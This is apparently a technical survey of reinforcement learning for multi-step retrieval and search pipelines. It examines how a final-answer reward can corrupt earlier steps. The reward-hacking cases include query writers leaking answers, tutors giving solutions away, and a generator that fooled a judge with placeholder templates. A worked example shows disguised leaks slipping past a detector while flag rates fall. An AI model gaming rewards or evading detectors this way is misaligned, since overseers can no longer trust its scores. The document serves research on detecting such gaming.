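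Freezing the answering model may also help a searcher on unfamiliar material. Neither s3's searcher nor Search-R1's had trained on medical questions. When Claude 3 Haiku answered such questions from Wikipedia, medical abstracts and textbooks, it averaged 76.6% with s3, 74.6% with plain search and no trained searcher, and 71.8% with Search-R1's searcher. Jiang and colleagues suspect that Search-R1 had learned shallow habits suited to its training questions. This is plausible, but the systems differ in so many ways that it is hard to attribute the result to joint training alone.

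### Training three steps together

Search-R1 has no separate roles, so it can't show which roles gain from training. MMOA-RAG is closer to a designed pipeline. Chen and colleagues trained its query rewriter, document selector and answer writer on one shared reward. They also rebuilt earlier systems on the same 8-billion-parameter model, including some that used RL on a single step. The table gives F1 scores on three sets of questions.

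| Training | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with plain search | 30.7 | 22.8 | 33.6 |
| Answer writer imitates reference answers | 44.5 | 43.4 | 44.4 |
| Same, plus RL on a query rewriter | 46.3 | 44.2 | 45.9 |
| Same, plus RL on a document selector | 44.5 | 43.3 | 45.8 |
| All three steps imitate, then RL on all three | 48.3 | 46.4 | 48.6 |

Imitating reference answers accounts for most of the improvement. On HotpotQA, training the answer writer this way adds almost 14 points, while adding the other two steps and tuning all three by RL adds about 4 more. Much of the gain from imitation probably comes from format again, since F1 penalises extra words and the untrained model had not been trained to give bare answers. Even so, the answer step got this gain without learning from the final reward.

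RL on the query rewriter alone raised scores by about 1 to 2 points. RL on the selector alone did not raise them on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require several facts, but added 1.4 points on AmbigQA, whose questions usually require only one. Training all the steps raised scores more than training either of these alone. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the steps learning to work together, but the comparison doesn't include a system with RL on the answer writer alone, so some of the extra gain may come from tuning that step.

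Chen and colleagues also left each step out of the joint RL in turn. The full system did best on all three sets of questions. Leaving out the selector did the least harm, and on AmbigQA leaving out the answer writer did the most. They think the answer writer learns to ignore irrelevant documents by itself, which leaves the selector less to do. These comparisons are only a rough guide, because the three steps share one set of weights. Unless the step left out of the reward ran on a separate copy of the weights, training the others could still change it.

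Removing a step from the pipeline gives a cleaner comparison. After imitation and joint RL, the full pipeline scored 48.3 on HotpotQA, compared with 47.9 without the selector and 47.1 without the query rewriter. In all three designs, joint RL added roughly 3 to 4 points over imitation on the multi-fact questions and 1 to 2 points on AmbigQA. Steps seem more likely to be poorly coordinated when a question requires a longer chain of facts.

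The imitation here was weak, though, which makes the gain from RL look larger. Instead of using people's judgements of which documents were useful, Chen and colleagues labelled a document useful if it shared any word, except very common ones, with the question or the reference answer. A search engine mostly returns documents that share words with the question, so this rule probably keeps nearly everything. They chose it because they expected the improvement to come mainly from RL and needed only a starting point that followed the right format. They had tried labels from a stronger language model and found the results disappointing. Joint RL might have added less to a selector trained on careful human labels.

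Swapping in a better frozen component raised scores more than any of this training did. Chen and colleagues trained with one document retriever, Contriever, and then tested the finished systems with two stronger ones. With one of these, BGE, the pipeline whose answer writer had only imitated reference answers rose from 44.5 to 54.3 on HotpotQA without further training, more than twice the gain from joint RL. MMOA-RAG also improved, to 56.5, but its lead over the best competing system fell from 1.8 points to 0.7. Joint tuning may have partly taught the system to cope with a poor retriever. Someone building the iron pipeline would do well to try a better index of medical studies before tuning any step for the final score.

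### Search agents in 2026

More recent work has kept the basic method of Search-R1 but examined more closely where its gains come from. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a model with only 0.8 billion parameters. They trained it only on questions from MuSiQue and tested it on seven question sets. Average exact match rose from 9.2% before training to 35.2% in the best run.

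Replacing a long default prompt with a minimal one multiplied the untrained model's exact match by 6.6, and choosing the best of twelve variants multiplied it by about 1.7 again. The 9.2% already includes these gains. If the comparison had started from the default prompt, RL would have appeared to produce a very large improvement, much of which a developer could have achieved by rewriting the prompt.

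Once the prompt has been chosen, the remaining gain seems to come less from format than it did for Search-R1. In one group of runs that used F1 as the reward, exact match rose by about 21 points to an average of 30.5% after at most 180 training steps. A more lenient measure, which accepts any answer containing the reference, rose by about 22 points. The model therefore learned more than how to phrase an answer, although part of what it learned was to finish.

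Jayadas and colleagues compared three final rewards, with three training runs for each: exact match, F1, and F1 with a minimum of 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format. Over the first 180 steps, exact match gave the worst result in every set of paired runs, even when the test itself was exact match. It averaged 27.1%, compared with 30.5% and 30.7% for the F1 rewards. Three runs per reward is a small sample, and one of the exact-match runs recovered later, so the disadvantage of exact match may partly be a slow start.

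On questions that require several facts, the models trained on exact match ended 22.8% of their attempts without an answer, compared with 12.7% for F1 and 5.0% for F1 with the minimum. When they did answer, their answers were no worse, and among completed attempts that used two searches, they were right most often. Jayadas and colleagues suggest that a small model rarely produces an exact match, so all five of its attempts at a question often score 0, and the model then learns nothing from them under GRPO. A wrong answer also scores no higher than an unfinished one, so training gives the model little reason to stop searching. By the end of one long run, the F1 model had cut its searches per question from 6.6 to 3.4, while the exact-match model still made 6.2.

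Sun, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSearch*, tried to train the stopping decision directly. After each search, their system has the model write a provisional answer, which training compares with the reference. If a provisional answer is right, the searches up to that point earn a reward, which is larger when there were fewer of them, and later searches incur a penalty. Each search also earns credit for any improvement over the best provisional answer so far:

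$$r_t = \mathrm{F1}(a_t, A) - \max_{t' < t} \mathrm{F1}(a_{t'}, A)$$

Here $a_t$ is the provisional answer after search $t$ and $A$ is the reference. Like other process rewards estimated from outcomes, this one doesn't measure the quality of the search step independently of the answer.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, Sun and colleagues reached an average exact match of 48.0%, against 46.8% for their own reproduction of Search-R1, and the number of searches per question fell from 2.36 to 1.27. At this size, the new reward mainly reduced the number of searches. With a 3-billion-parameter model, exact match rose from 32.9% to 44.3%, but the number of searches fell by less. When the researchers removed the reward for efficient searching from the smaller model's training, exact match fell by only one point, but the number of searches more than doubled, to 3.28.

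*R²-Searcher* (2026) scores searching and reasoning separately. A model that had only imitated example searches scored 39.2 for search and 20.5 for reasoning. After RL the scores were 58.0 and 43.3, and exact match rose from 16.2% to 38.1%. Imitation had evidently taught searching better than reasoning, while RL improved reasoning more. These separate scores are better evidence that the later steps can gain from RL than Search-R1's exact-match score, which mixes reasoning with format. However, the reward depended on more than correct answers. It included a penalty for "lazy" searching, because without one the agent could maximise its reward by searching once and skipping further reasoning.

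Other systems also add a separate score for search to the final reward, and their experiments suggest that the final reward contributes less than one might expect. *CoSearch* (2026) trains a document ranker together with the agent that uses it. Removing the final-answer reward from the ranker's training lowered average F1 by a relative 1.4%, while removing a direct score for ranking quality lowered it by 2.8%. *Agentic-R* likewise needed both answer correctness and the relevance of each passage to train its retriever well. *SmartSearch* (2026) chose example searches for imitation by query quality as well as by the final answer. The resulting model did better with 60% of the training data than one trained on examples chosen by the final answer alone. For the iron pipeline, this suggests first scoring queries by whether they find the known studies, and adding the final reward only if it still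 improves the results.

Freezing a component can also reduce performance. In *OASES* (2026), an evaluator judges the state of a search as it proceeds, and its judgements serve as process rewards. Training the evaluator alongside the searcher worked better than using a frozen one, even when the frozen evaluator was OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Using the search model itself as the evaluator, without training it for that job, also worked less well than training the evaluator. A possible reason, according to the paper, is that RL specialises the model for searching and weakens its ability to judge a search.

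## How can a reward on the final answer corrupt an earlier step?

Tuning a search step for the final score can raise accuracy by several points, but nobody can tell from the score why accuracy rose. A query writer may have learned to find better evidence or to put the likely answer in its queries. A two-step pipeline is enough to show why training treats both behaviors alike.

### What the update contains

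A writer receives a question $x$ and sends a message $m$ with probability $\pi_\theta(m \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. A frozen reader turns the message into an answer $y$ with probability $\rho(y \mid m)$, and a grader gives that answer a score $R(y)$. The average score is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_m \pi_\theta(m \mid x)\,V(m), \qquad V(m) = \sum_y \rho(y \mid m)\,R(y)$$

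$V(m)$ is the average score the reader gets from message $m$. Training changes only $\pi_\theta$. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_m \pi_\theta(m \mid x)\,V(m)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m \mid x)\big]$$

Apart from the baseline, which reduces noise without changing the average, this is the familiar policy-gradient rule.

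Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named this rule REINFORCE. He proved that in networks where every unit receives the same single number as its reward, the average update never points away from higher expected reward. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, extended the rule to chains that mix random and deterministic steps. They noted that in a chain like this one, the later step's probabilities drop out of the formula. A developer can therefore train a query writer against a closed commercial model that they can run but not inspect. However, the update carries no information about how the reader used the message.

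The message and the score are all that the update contains. The designer's description of the step may be in the writer's prompt, where it affects what the writer tends to produce at the start, but following it earns nothing. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, restate a known result that makes this exact. Suppose training also penalizes the writer, with strength $\beta$, for drifting from its starting version $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy is then

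$$\pi^*(m \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(m \mid x)\,e^{V(m)/\beta}$$

Under the drift penalty, two messages that score equally well keep their starting odds relative to each other, even if one is an honest rewrite and the other a cheat. If the cheat scores higher by $\Delta$, its odds against the honest message grow by a factor of $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. Without the penalty, ordinary gradient training further favors whichever of two equally good messages is already more common.

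### Three ways to score without doing the job

**Carrying forbidden information.** Step 1 of the iron pipeline should pass on a more precise question. It could instead write, "Given that iron reduces fatigue in women with low iron stores, how much does it help people who are tired but not anaemic?" Step 5 reads this question and can repeat the claim about women with low iron stores even if the passages don't support it. This is called leakage, because a step passes information through an interface that its role does not allow it to pass.

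Li, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains*, studied pipelines in which a large model rewrites retrieved text for a smaller reader. Deleting the correct answer from the rewritten text cut the reader's F1 score by 28 to 64 points more than deleting a random span of the same length. This is not gaming, since a rewriter of evidence may legitimately include the answer and these rewriters were only prompted, not trained with RL, but it shows how much a writer could gain by gaming. Adding the answer to the start of rewritten text that lacked it raised F1 by at most 9.7 points, and adding it to the middle usually lowered F1. A writer would therefore have to find wording that its particular reader acts on, which is the sort of thing RL is good at.

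**An earlier step can make a later test easier to pass.** Step 6 compares the draft only with the extracted passages, so if step 4 leaves out the trial that found no benefit, a one-sided draft passes. Something similar happened in *Debate as Reward* (2026), which trained a model to propose scientific ideas. A judge model compared each proposal with the abstract of a real paper. The generator learned to submit a template with placeholders instead of an idea, and the judge filled in the idea from the abstract and gave full marks for the match. The average reward stayed near zero for six epochs, then climbed to almost 1 by the eleventh. The researchers found the problem by reading the samples with full marks, and they changed the judge.

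**Performing the step for show.** Step 5 might answer from what its language model already remembers about iron, while steps 2 to 4 produce respectable queries and passages that have no influence on the answer. $V(m)$ is then the same number $c$ for every message, and the gradient vanishes:

$$\sum_m c\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(m \mid x) = c\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

On average, training does not improve the idle step. How the step changes depends on sampling noise or on any side term in the reward, such as a length penalty. The model can also get the answer from the input, as Soubki and colleagues' model did when it learned to follow hints. A similar model in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) failed when the researchers removed or replaced the hint. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that a reward for matching the final answer may also explain why models guess at answers to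 science problems and then verify them instead of deriving them.

A developer can tell a leaking step from an idle one by changing its message. Removing the answer from a leaking step's message makes accuracy collapse, while replacing an idle step's message with one from another question has no effect. Researchers have also produced leakage in a controlled task about loan decisions. In another task, where a model writes tests for its own code, they got the model to write easier tests.

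### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that a writer rephrases problems for a frozen reader, which gets 60% of them right when the rephrasing is honest. The writer could instead guess the answer and insert it. If its guess is right 80% of the time and the reader copies it 95% of the time, the pipeline gets $0.80 \times 0.95 = 76\%$ right, assuming the reader is wrong whenever it doesn't copy the guess.

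The developer now adds a leak detector and subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each leak it catches. If it catches a share $c$ of leaks, leaking earns $0.76 - 0.5c$ on average, which drops to 0.60 when $c$ is 32%. For a penalty of size $\lambda$, the detector has to catch

$$c \ge \frac{V_{\text{leak}} - V_{\text{honest}}}{\lambda}$$

A penalty of 1 would lower the required detection rate to 16%, while a penalty below 0.16 would fail even with a perfect detector. If the detector also flags 10% of honest messages, it needs to catch 42% of leaks.

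But some leaks are harder to catch than others. Suppose that at the start 90% of messages are honest, 8% state the answer plainly and 2% hide it in the wording.

| Message | Right answers | Share flagged | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest rephrasing | 60% | 0% | 0.60 |
| Answer stated plainly | 76% | 90% | 0.31 |
| Answer worked into the wording | 76% | 10% | 0.71 |

The detector catches 74% of all leaks at this point, more than twice the required 32%. But training makes plain leaks rarer, because they get less reward than honest messages, and disguised leaks more common, because they get more. With $\beta = 0.05$, the formula for the best policy gives 83% honest messages, 17% disguised leaks and almost no plain ones. Leaks have risen from 10% to 17% of messages, while the share of messages the detector flags has fallen from 7.4% to 1.7%, so a developer watching the flags would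 conclude that the problem was going away. With a weaker drift penalty, $\beta = 0.02$, 84% of messages are disguised leaks. The 32% requirement therefore applies to the least detectable leak that the writer can find and the reader can still understand, not to the average leak.

Leaking raises the pipeline's accuracy from 60% to 76% but defeats the purpose of using two steps. That purpose can't have been accuracy alone, because the writer would get 80% by answering by itself. With leaking, a better reader can no longer help much, since copying the writer's guesses can't take accuracy above 80%. If the leaking and honest pipelines succeed independently of each other, 14% of all problems are ones the honest pipeline would get right and the leaking one gets wrong. On unfamiliar problems, where the writer's guesses are right only 40% of the time, the leaking pipeline scores 38%, though honest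 rephrasing might have helped as much there as on familiar problems.

### Tutors that give the answer away

Tutoring has the same structure, and the loss there is obvious because a tutor who supplies the answer teaches nothing. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a 7-billion-parameter tutor through conversations with a frozen student model. The reward was how often the student solved the problem afterwards, with the conversation still in its context, minus a penalty $\lambda$ if any judge model flagged the tutor for giving away the solution or teaching badly.

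Before training, the tutor gave away the solution in 29.3% of conversations and raised the student's success rate by 11.3 points. RL without a penalty for giving away the solution increased these figures to 89.5% and 36.2 points. With a penalty of 0.5, the tutor gave away the solution in 25.1% of conversations and the gain was 30.9 points. With a penalty of 1.5, it did so in 5.4% and the gain was 21.2 points. The leak rate didn't fall steadily in between (10.6% at 0.75 and 18.4% at 1.0), so chance differences between runs probably matter. A judge from a different model family measured these rates, which guards against a tutor that had only learned to fool the training judge. Tutors trained with low penalties also gave the answer away in fragments, such as asking "2+3=?", which are harder for a detector to classify.

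Removing the reward for giving away the answer can work less well than penalising the tutor for doing so. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) tested the student on a new variant of the problem and hid everything the tutor had said, so that only the student's own notes could help. Giving away the answer no longer raised the reward, but a 4-billion-parameter tutor trained this way still gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% when explicit checks penalised this. The student's gain was almost the same, at 0.23 and 0.25 of the possible improvement. This fits the formula above, which implies that behaviour that doesn't affect the reward tends to stay as common as it was. Macina and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a 30-point difference is large.

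Their largest tutor also stopped asking students to work independently, because the benefit of doing so appears over several problems and each training conversation covered only one.

### ReQueR, a rewriter trained against frozen solvers

*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes ReQueR, a system very similar to the invented example. A 4-billion-parameter "refiner" rewrites a problem, and a frozen "solver" sees only the rewritten version. The researchers first trained the refiner to imitate 6,144 rewrites, drafted by a larger model and curated by the researchers. They then trained it by RL on 2,048 mathematics problems, with eight rewrites of each and a reward of 1 whenever the solver's answer was right.

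The paper describes leakage as the way a refiner would game this reward: it puts the answer into the rewrite, scores well in training and then suffers "catastrophic failure" with new solvers. A likely reason is that a small refiner's guess helps a solver weaker than itself but misleads a stronger one. To discourage this, the researchers subtract a penalty when a rewrite makes the reference answer suspiciously easy to predict:

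$$R = \mathbb{1}[\hat y = y^*] - \lambda\,\mathbb{1}\!\left[\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y^* \mid x)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y^* \mid x') + \epsilon} > \tau\right]$$

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y^* \mid q) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{L}\log P(y^* \mid q)\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the original problem, $x'$ is the rewrite, $\hat y$ is the solver's answer, and $y^*$ is the reference answer, which is $L$ tokens long. $P$ is the probability that a separate judge model assigns to the reference answer immediately after the problem, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. PPL, the perplexity, measures how hard the answer is for the judge to predict. A value of 1 means the judge gives the answer probability 1, and a value of 36 is equivalent to choosing among 36 equally likely tokens at each step. The penalty $\lambda$ is 1 and the threshold $\tau$ is 5, so a rewrite loses 1 point if it makes the answer more than five times as predictable.

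This test can catch paraphrases of the answer, which a search for its exact text would miss. For one problem whose answer is 7, the perplexity was 35.8. Adding the remark that the answer equals $2^3 - 1$ reduced it to 2.05, a ratio of 17.5. Rewording "What is 1+1?" gave a ratio of only 1.17, because the answer was already predictable.

When researchers deliberately inserted leaks into a set of rewrites, a threshold of 5 caught 87% of the leaks and a threshold of 10 caught half. A catch rate of 87% would be ample in the invented example, but RL, unlike the researchers, would favour leaks that stay under the threshold. With a threshold of 5, a hint that lowers the perplexity from 35.8 to 7.5 incurs no penalty. Perplexity also cannot fall below 1, so the ratio cannot exceed the perplexity of the original problem. If the judge already gives the right answer one time in four, a rewrite can state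 the answer outright and the ratio will still be at most 4. The penalty therefore offers little protection for multiple-choice or yes/no questions, and the iron question is nearly one of those.

It is also hard to separate clarifying a problem from solving it. Zhou and colleagues present as a success one rewrite that turns "the sum of all of the multiples of 3 between 100 and 200" into the sum of an arithmetic series from 102 to 198 in steps of 3. The refiner has done part of the solving, and whether that counts as leakage depends on what the designer wanted the step to do.

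ReQueR also switches between three solvers during training, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. When all eight rewrites of a problem fail, the problem moves to the next stronger solver, and when all eight succeed, it moves to the next weaker one, because the refiner learns nothing from eight equal outcomes. Zhou and colleagues also intend the variety to stop the refiner from adapting to one solver's quirks. It can't do much against leaks, since any of these solvers can copy an answer. As the refiner improved, training shifted towards the weaker solvers, which probably strengthened the incentive to leak, because weaker solvers gain most from being given the answer.

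The researchers removed each component in turn and measured the accuracy of three solvers on two mathematics tests.

| Solver and test | Original problem | Imitation only | Full ReQueR | No leak penalty | No changing pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, MATH-500 | 49.1% | 50.7% | 54.4% | 53.8% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM-Plus | 45.3% | 50.4% | 61.6% | 59.4% | 54.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 46.1% | 48.6% | 54.0% | 53.3% | 48.2% |
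| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Plus | 67.2% | 68.5% | 71.8% | 70.1% | 68.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH-500 | 76.7% | 78.7% | 83.0% | 81.2% | 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, GSM-Plus | 81.8% | 82.8% | 85.4% | 83.8% | 83.0% |

Removing the leak penalty lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 2.2 points, and the refiner still did better than one trained by imitation alone. The drop was far from catastrophic, even with the Llama and 72-billion-parameter solvers, which were not used in the refiner's training. Removing the changing pool lowered accuracy more, by 2.3 to 6.7 points. Without the penalty, validation accuracy rose quickly and then declined late in training, so a longer run might have done more damage. Accuracy is also a poor measure of leakage, because a successful leak raises it. Someone would have to read the rewrites, or tamper with them, to find out how often each refiner gave the answer away.

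### When the shortcut doesn't take hold

The update rule leads to gaming only if cheating earns more reward than honest work. In the invented example, leaking earns more only if the writer's guesses are right more than 63% of the time. On hard search questions, guesses are right far less often. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) looked at 366 questions on which some agents found the key evidence and others didn't. Agents that found it answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and those that missed it 2.2%. A step that only pretended to search would earn almost no reward on such questions. The iron question is more vulnerable, since a language model may well remember the expected answer. Developers can reduce the reward for cheating by training on questions that the model can't answer from memory.

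RL also can't reinforce a shortcut until the model has produced it. ReQueR makes six passes over 2,048 problems with eight rewrites each, or about 98,000 messages. A trick that the starting model would produce once in a thousand messages will appear about a hundred times, while one it would produce once in ten million will probably never appear. However, a long period of training without problems is weak evidence of safety, as the six uneventful epochs in *Debate as Reward* show.

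Training may eliminate a shortcut that works on only a few questions, even after the model has found it. Li, Pandey and Chen trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems, with a grader that also accepted one particular wrong answer to each. Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of the answers that earned a reward. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training cut this share to 2.5%, because every problem that rejected the answer made it less likely on the others too. When the grader accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, no problem discouraged it, and the share ended at 16% on average, with wide variation between runs. A higher learning rate raised the share by 60 percentage points. The experiment tested one repeated answer, whereas a leaking writer inserts a different answer each time. But inserting its best guess is a single habit that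 works on nearly every question, so it should behave more like the wrong answer that was accepted on every problem.

Finally, the interface limits what message a step can send. Step 3 passes on only document numbers, so it can't write "yes, iron helps", though it can still slant the answer by its choice of studies. A frozen reader limits the message further, because an odd phrase or an unusual ordering of documents can't stand for "yes" unless the reader already responds to it as "yes". A reader that trains alongside the writer can learn that meaning.

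## Do steps keep their intended meaning when they are trained together?

Search pipelines pass text from step to step, and only a careful reader can tell whether a sentence still serves its intended purpose. Before such pipelines used language models, researchers studied systems whose steps pass on named quantities, such as whether an x-ray shows a bone spur, which anyone with the right labels can check. Several teams trained the same named steps both separately and together. Unlike the iron pipeline, most of these systems pass numbers between steps, so training can calculate how a small change in each number would alter the final error and adjust the earlier step accordingly. RL on text gives the earlier step only a score, as in the two-step derivation, so hidden codes are probably easier to learn in the older systems.

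### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model is a two-step pipeline. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one to grade arthritis in knee x-rays. A concept predictor $g$ scores the x-ray for ten features radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. A label predictor $f$ then computes the grade from those ten scores alone. They built another that scores bird photographs for 112 attributes, such as wing colour, and uses those scores to identify the species from 200 options. In the x-ray model, a radiologist who disagrees with the bone-spur score can overwrite it and get a new grade, but this helps only if the score actually represents bone spurs.

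Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two steps. In independent training, $g$ learns from people's concept labels and $f$ learns from the true concepts, so $f$ first meets $g$'s predictions at test time. In sequential training, $g$ learns in the same way, and $f$ then learns from $g$'s predictions, mistakes included. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

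Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its correct label and $c_{ij}$ the true value of its $j$th concept. $L_Y$ measures the error in the final label and $L_C$ the error in each concept. The larger $\lambda$ is, the more the concept errors count relative to the error in the final label.

| Training | X-ray grade, typical error (scale 0 to 3) | Bird species wrong | Bird attributes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
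| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| One network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% | – |

Joint training seems worthwhile here, since it named more birds correctly than separate training and its attribute scores were no less accurate. It also kept an advantage of using concepts, which is that changes in background cause fewer errors. When Koh and colleagues gave each species a characteristic background in training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test, the network without concepts misidentified the species 62.7% of the time, while the joint and independent models both did so 48.2% of the time.

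On the x-rays, replacing just two predicted concepts with their true values cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 in most of the models. But in a joint model with $\lambda$ set to only 0.01, replacing predictions with true values slightly increased the error, evidently because the label predictor had come to rely on something in the scores other than the concepts.

### What accurate scores can hide

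Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found the same thing in x-ray models trained with the original, higher $\lambda$ of 1. They let each model pass on only one of the ten concepts. A single concept is a poor predictor of the grade. For the tenth concept, a predictor given the true value had an error of 0.80, and the independent and sequential models had similar errors of 0.79 and 0.75. The joint model had an error of 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 it reached with all ten concepts, because the single number it passed on also encoded the grade.

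Margeloiu and colleagues mapped which parts of a bird photograph influenced the "wing pattern" score. Even the independently trained models responded to the whole bird, as the jointly trained ones did. The researchers suspect that the mapping methods may partly explain this.

A step can leak information beyond its intended meaning even when it isn't trained for the final result. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) took handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained a first step to give the probabilities that a digit was a 4 or a 5. They then fixed that step and trained a second one to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two probabilities. The true answer to both questions was always "no", so the second step should have had to guess, yet it was right 69% of the time. The probabilities are "soft" scores that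 vary with how much a digit resembles a 4 or a 5, so they carry information about its shape.

Jointly trained models make far more use of this room. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label depended on whether at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the model had concept labels for only two of them. When those two disagree, the label depends entirely on the third. A predictor given the true values of the two labelled concepts reached an AUC of 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The joint model reached 0.999 because its scores for those two concepts also contained information about the third quantity. Adding an extra, unlabelled number to the interface didn't prevent this.

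Later work tried to measure leakage directly. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare how much a predicted concept $\hat c_i$ reveals about the label with how much the true concept $c_i$ does:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

$I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the label. The score was close to zero for independently trained models with "hard" yes-or-no concepts. In joint models it fell as $\lambda$ rose but levelled off above zero, and at very high $\lambda$ the models began to learn the final task badly.

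A step can lose its intended meaning without any sign of it in ordinary accuracy figures. Parisini and colleagues trained two joint models on the same artificial data. Their concept accuracies were 99.3% and 99.5%, and their label accuracies were 99.0% and 99.1%. When the models were given the true concepts in place of their own predictions, one lost no accuracy, while the other fell 30 points below a predictor trained on true concepts. A developer can easily run a similar test on a language-model pipeline by replacing a step's message with a correct one written by a person and checking whether the final score drops. In a concept model, a drop shows leakage, but the absence of a drop doesn't rule it out.

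A low leakage score also doesn't prove that a model's concepts affect its predictions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a score of 0.002 for one design and 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model, based on a single training run of each. The low-scoring design predicts the label from the image without using its concepts, so leaking extra information into them would not improve its predictions.

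### When the list of concepts is incomplete

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should stop trying to remove all leakage. People can rarely list every concept a task needs, and a model limited to the listed ones will then be inaccurate. With 22 of the bird attributes instead of 112, an independently trained model named the species correctly 47.6% of the time. A model with 500 extra unlabelled numbers beside the 22 attributes reached 73.3%, and its attribute scores were almost as accurate.

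With the extra numbers alone, the attributes would have lost their intended role, since a model of this kind normally stops responding properly to corrections. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga overwrites the predicted attributes with their true values during training and penalises the model if it then gets the label wrong. This teaches the label predictor to use the attributes for what they mean and the other numbers for the rest. For a given species, this model shared an average of 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted inputs with the independent model. Two independent models trained from different random starts shared 4.5, and a model with the extra numbers but no overwriting shared only 2.0.

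Whether this counts as keeping the meaning depends on what the concepts are for. A birdwatcher can correct "black wings" and get a better answer, which is useful. But Parisini and colleagues call a model interpretable when a person can trace its output entirely to the named concepts, and nobody can do that when the output also depends on 500 unnamed numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list of concepts gives only a partial explanation anyway. Such a list does only partly explain what distinguishes a species, but in a leak-free model it fully explains the model's own decision, even if that decision is often wrong. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts as legitimate the worry that leaked information includes accidental patterns that fail on new data.

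### Modules that did other modules' work

Neural module networks have more steps, and their designers name each one. To check the sentence "all the dogs are black" against a picture, the network is meant to find the dogs, pick out the black ones, count both groups and compare the counts. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) tested whether the modules perform their intended steps when training uses only the final true-or-false answer. They gave the network the correct sequence of modules for each sentence, and experts marked what each module should have picked out in 536 examples.

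The basic network judged 71.2% of sentences correctly, close to the 71.7% of a network without modules. But its modules scored only 0.11 out of a possible 0.89 for picking out the right objects. In one example, "find dogs" missed a dog because the "find" module had merged with the filtering step. This was partly because the counting module received the image features as well as the list of objects. It could therefore find the objects itself, so training on the final answer did little to teach the "find" module to do so.

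Subramanian and colleagues replaced it with a counter that uses only each object's probability and how far the objects overlap. This raised the modules' score to 0.28 and lowered accuracy to 69.6%. Training "find" and "filter" beforehand on labelled objects from another dataset raised the score to 0.36 and left accuracy unchanged. Hiding the rest of the sentence from each module, so that the word "red" couldn't affect "find car", brought the score to 0.47 and accuracy to 68.7%. The final score was a large improvement but still only about half the maximum possible.

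For questions about written passages, the researchers generated labels for some of the modules by rule instead of asking people for them. With these labels, the modules' average error fell from 11.2 to 6.5, and the answer score rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. The labels also helped with unfamiliar questions. A network trained on questions about maximums and tested on questions about minimums scored 78.3 with the labels and 32.3 without them. The picture task showed no such benefit, and the network with the least faithful modules tended to do best on new kinds of sentence.

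### A retriever that stopped responding

The paper that introduced RAG, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), describes a retrieval step that lost its function on some tasks. The part of the retriever that turns a question into a search was trained together with the text generator, using only the desired final text. This worked well on factual questions. In preliminary experiments on some other tasks, such as writing stories, the retriever "collapsed" and fetched the same documents whatever the input was. The generator learned to ignore them, and the system did no better than the generator alone.

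The paper suggests two possible causes: a story needs few specific facts, and a long target text may give the retriever a less informative training signal. In the first case, the retriever becomes an idle step, as in the two-step derivation. Retrieval can also stop contributing for only some inputs. On one question set, the system learned to fetch a particular set of documents when retrieval was unlikely to help. That may be a sensible way of fetching nothing, but it would mislead anyone who read those documents as evidence for the answer.

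### Language drift

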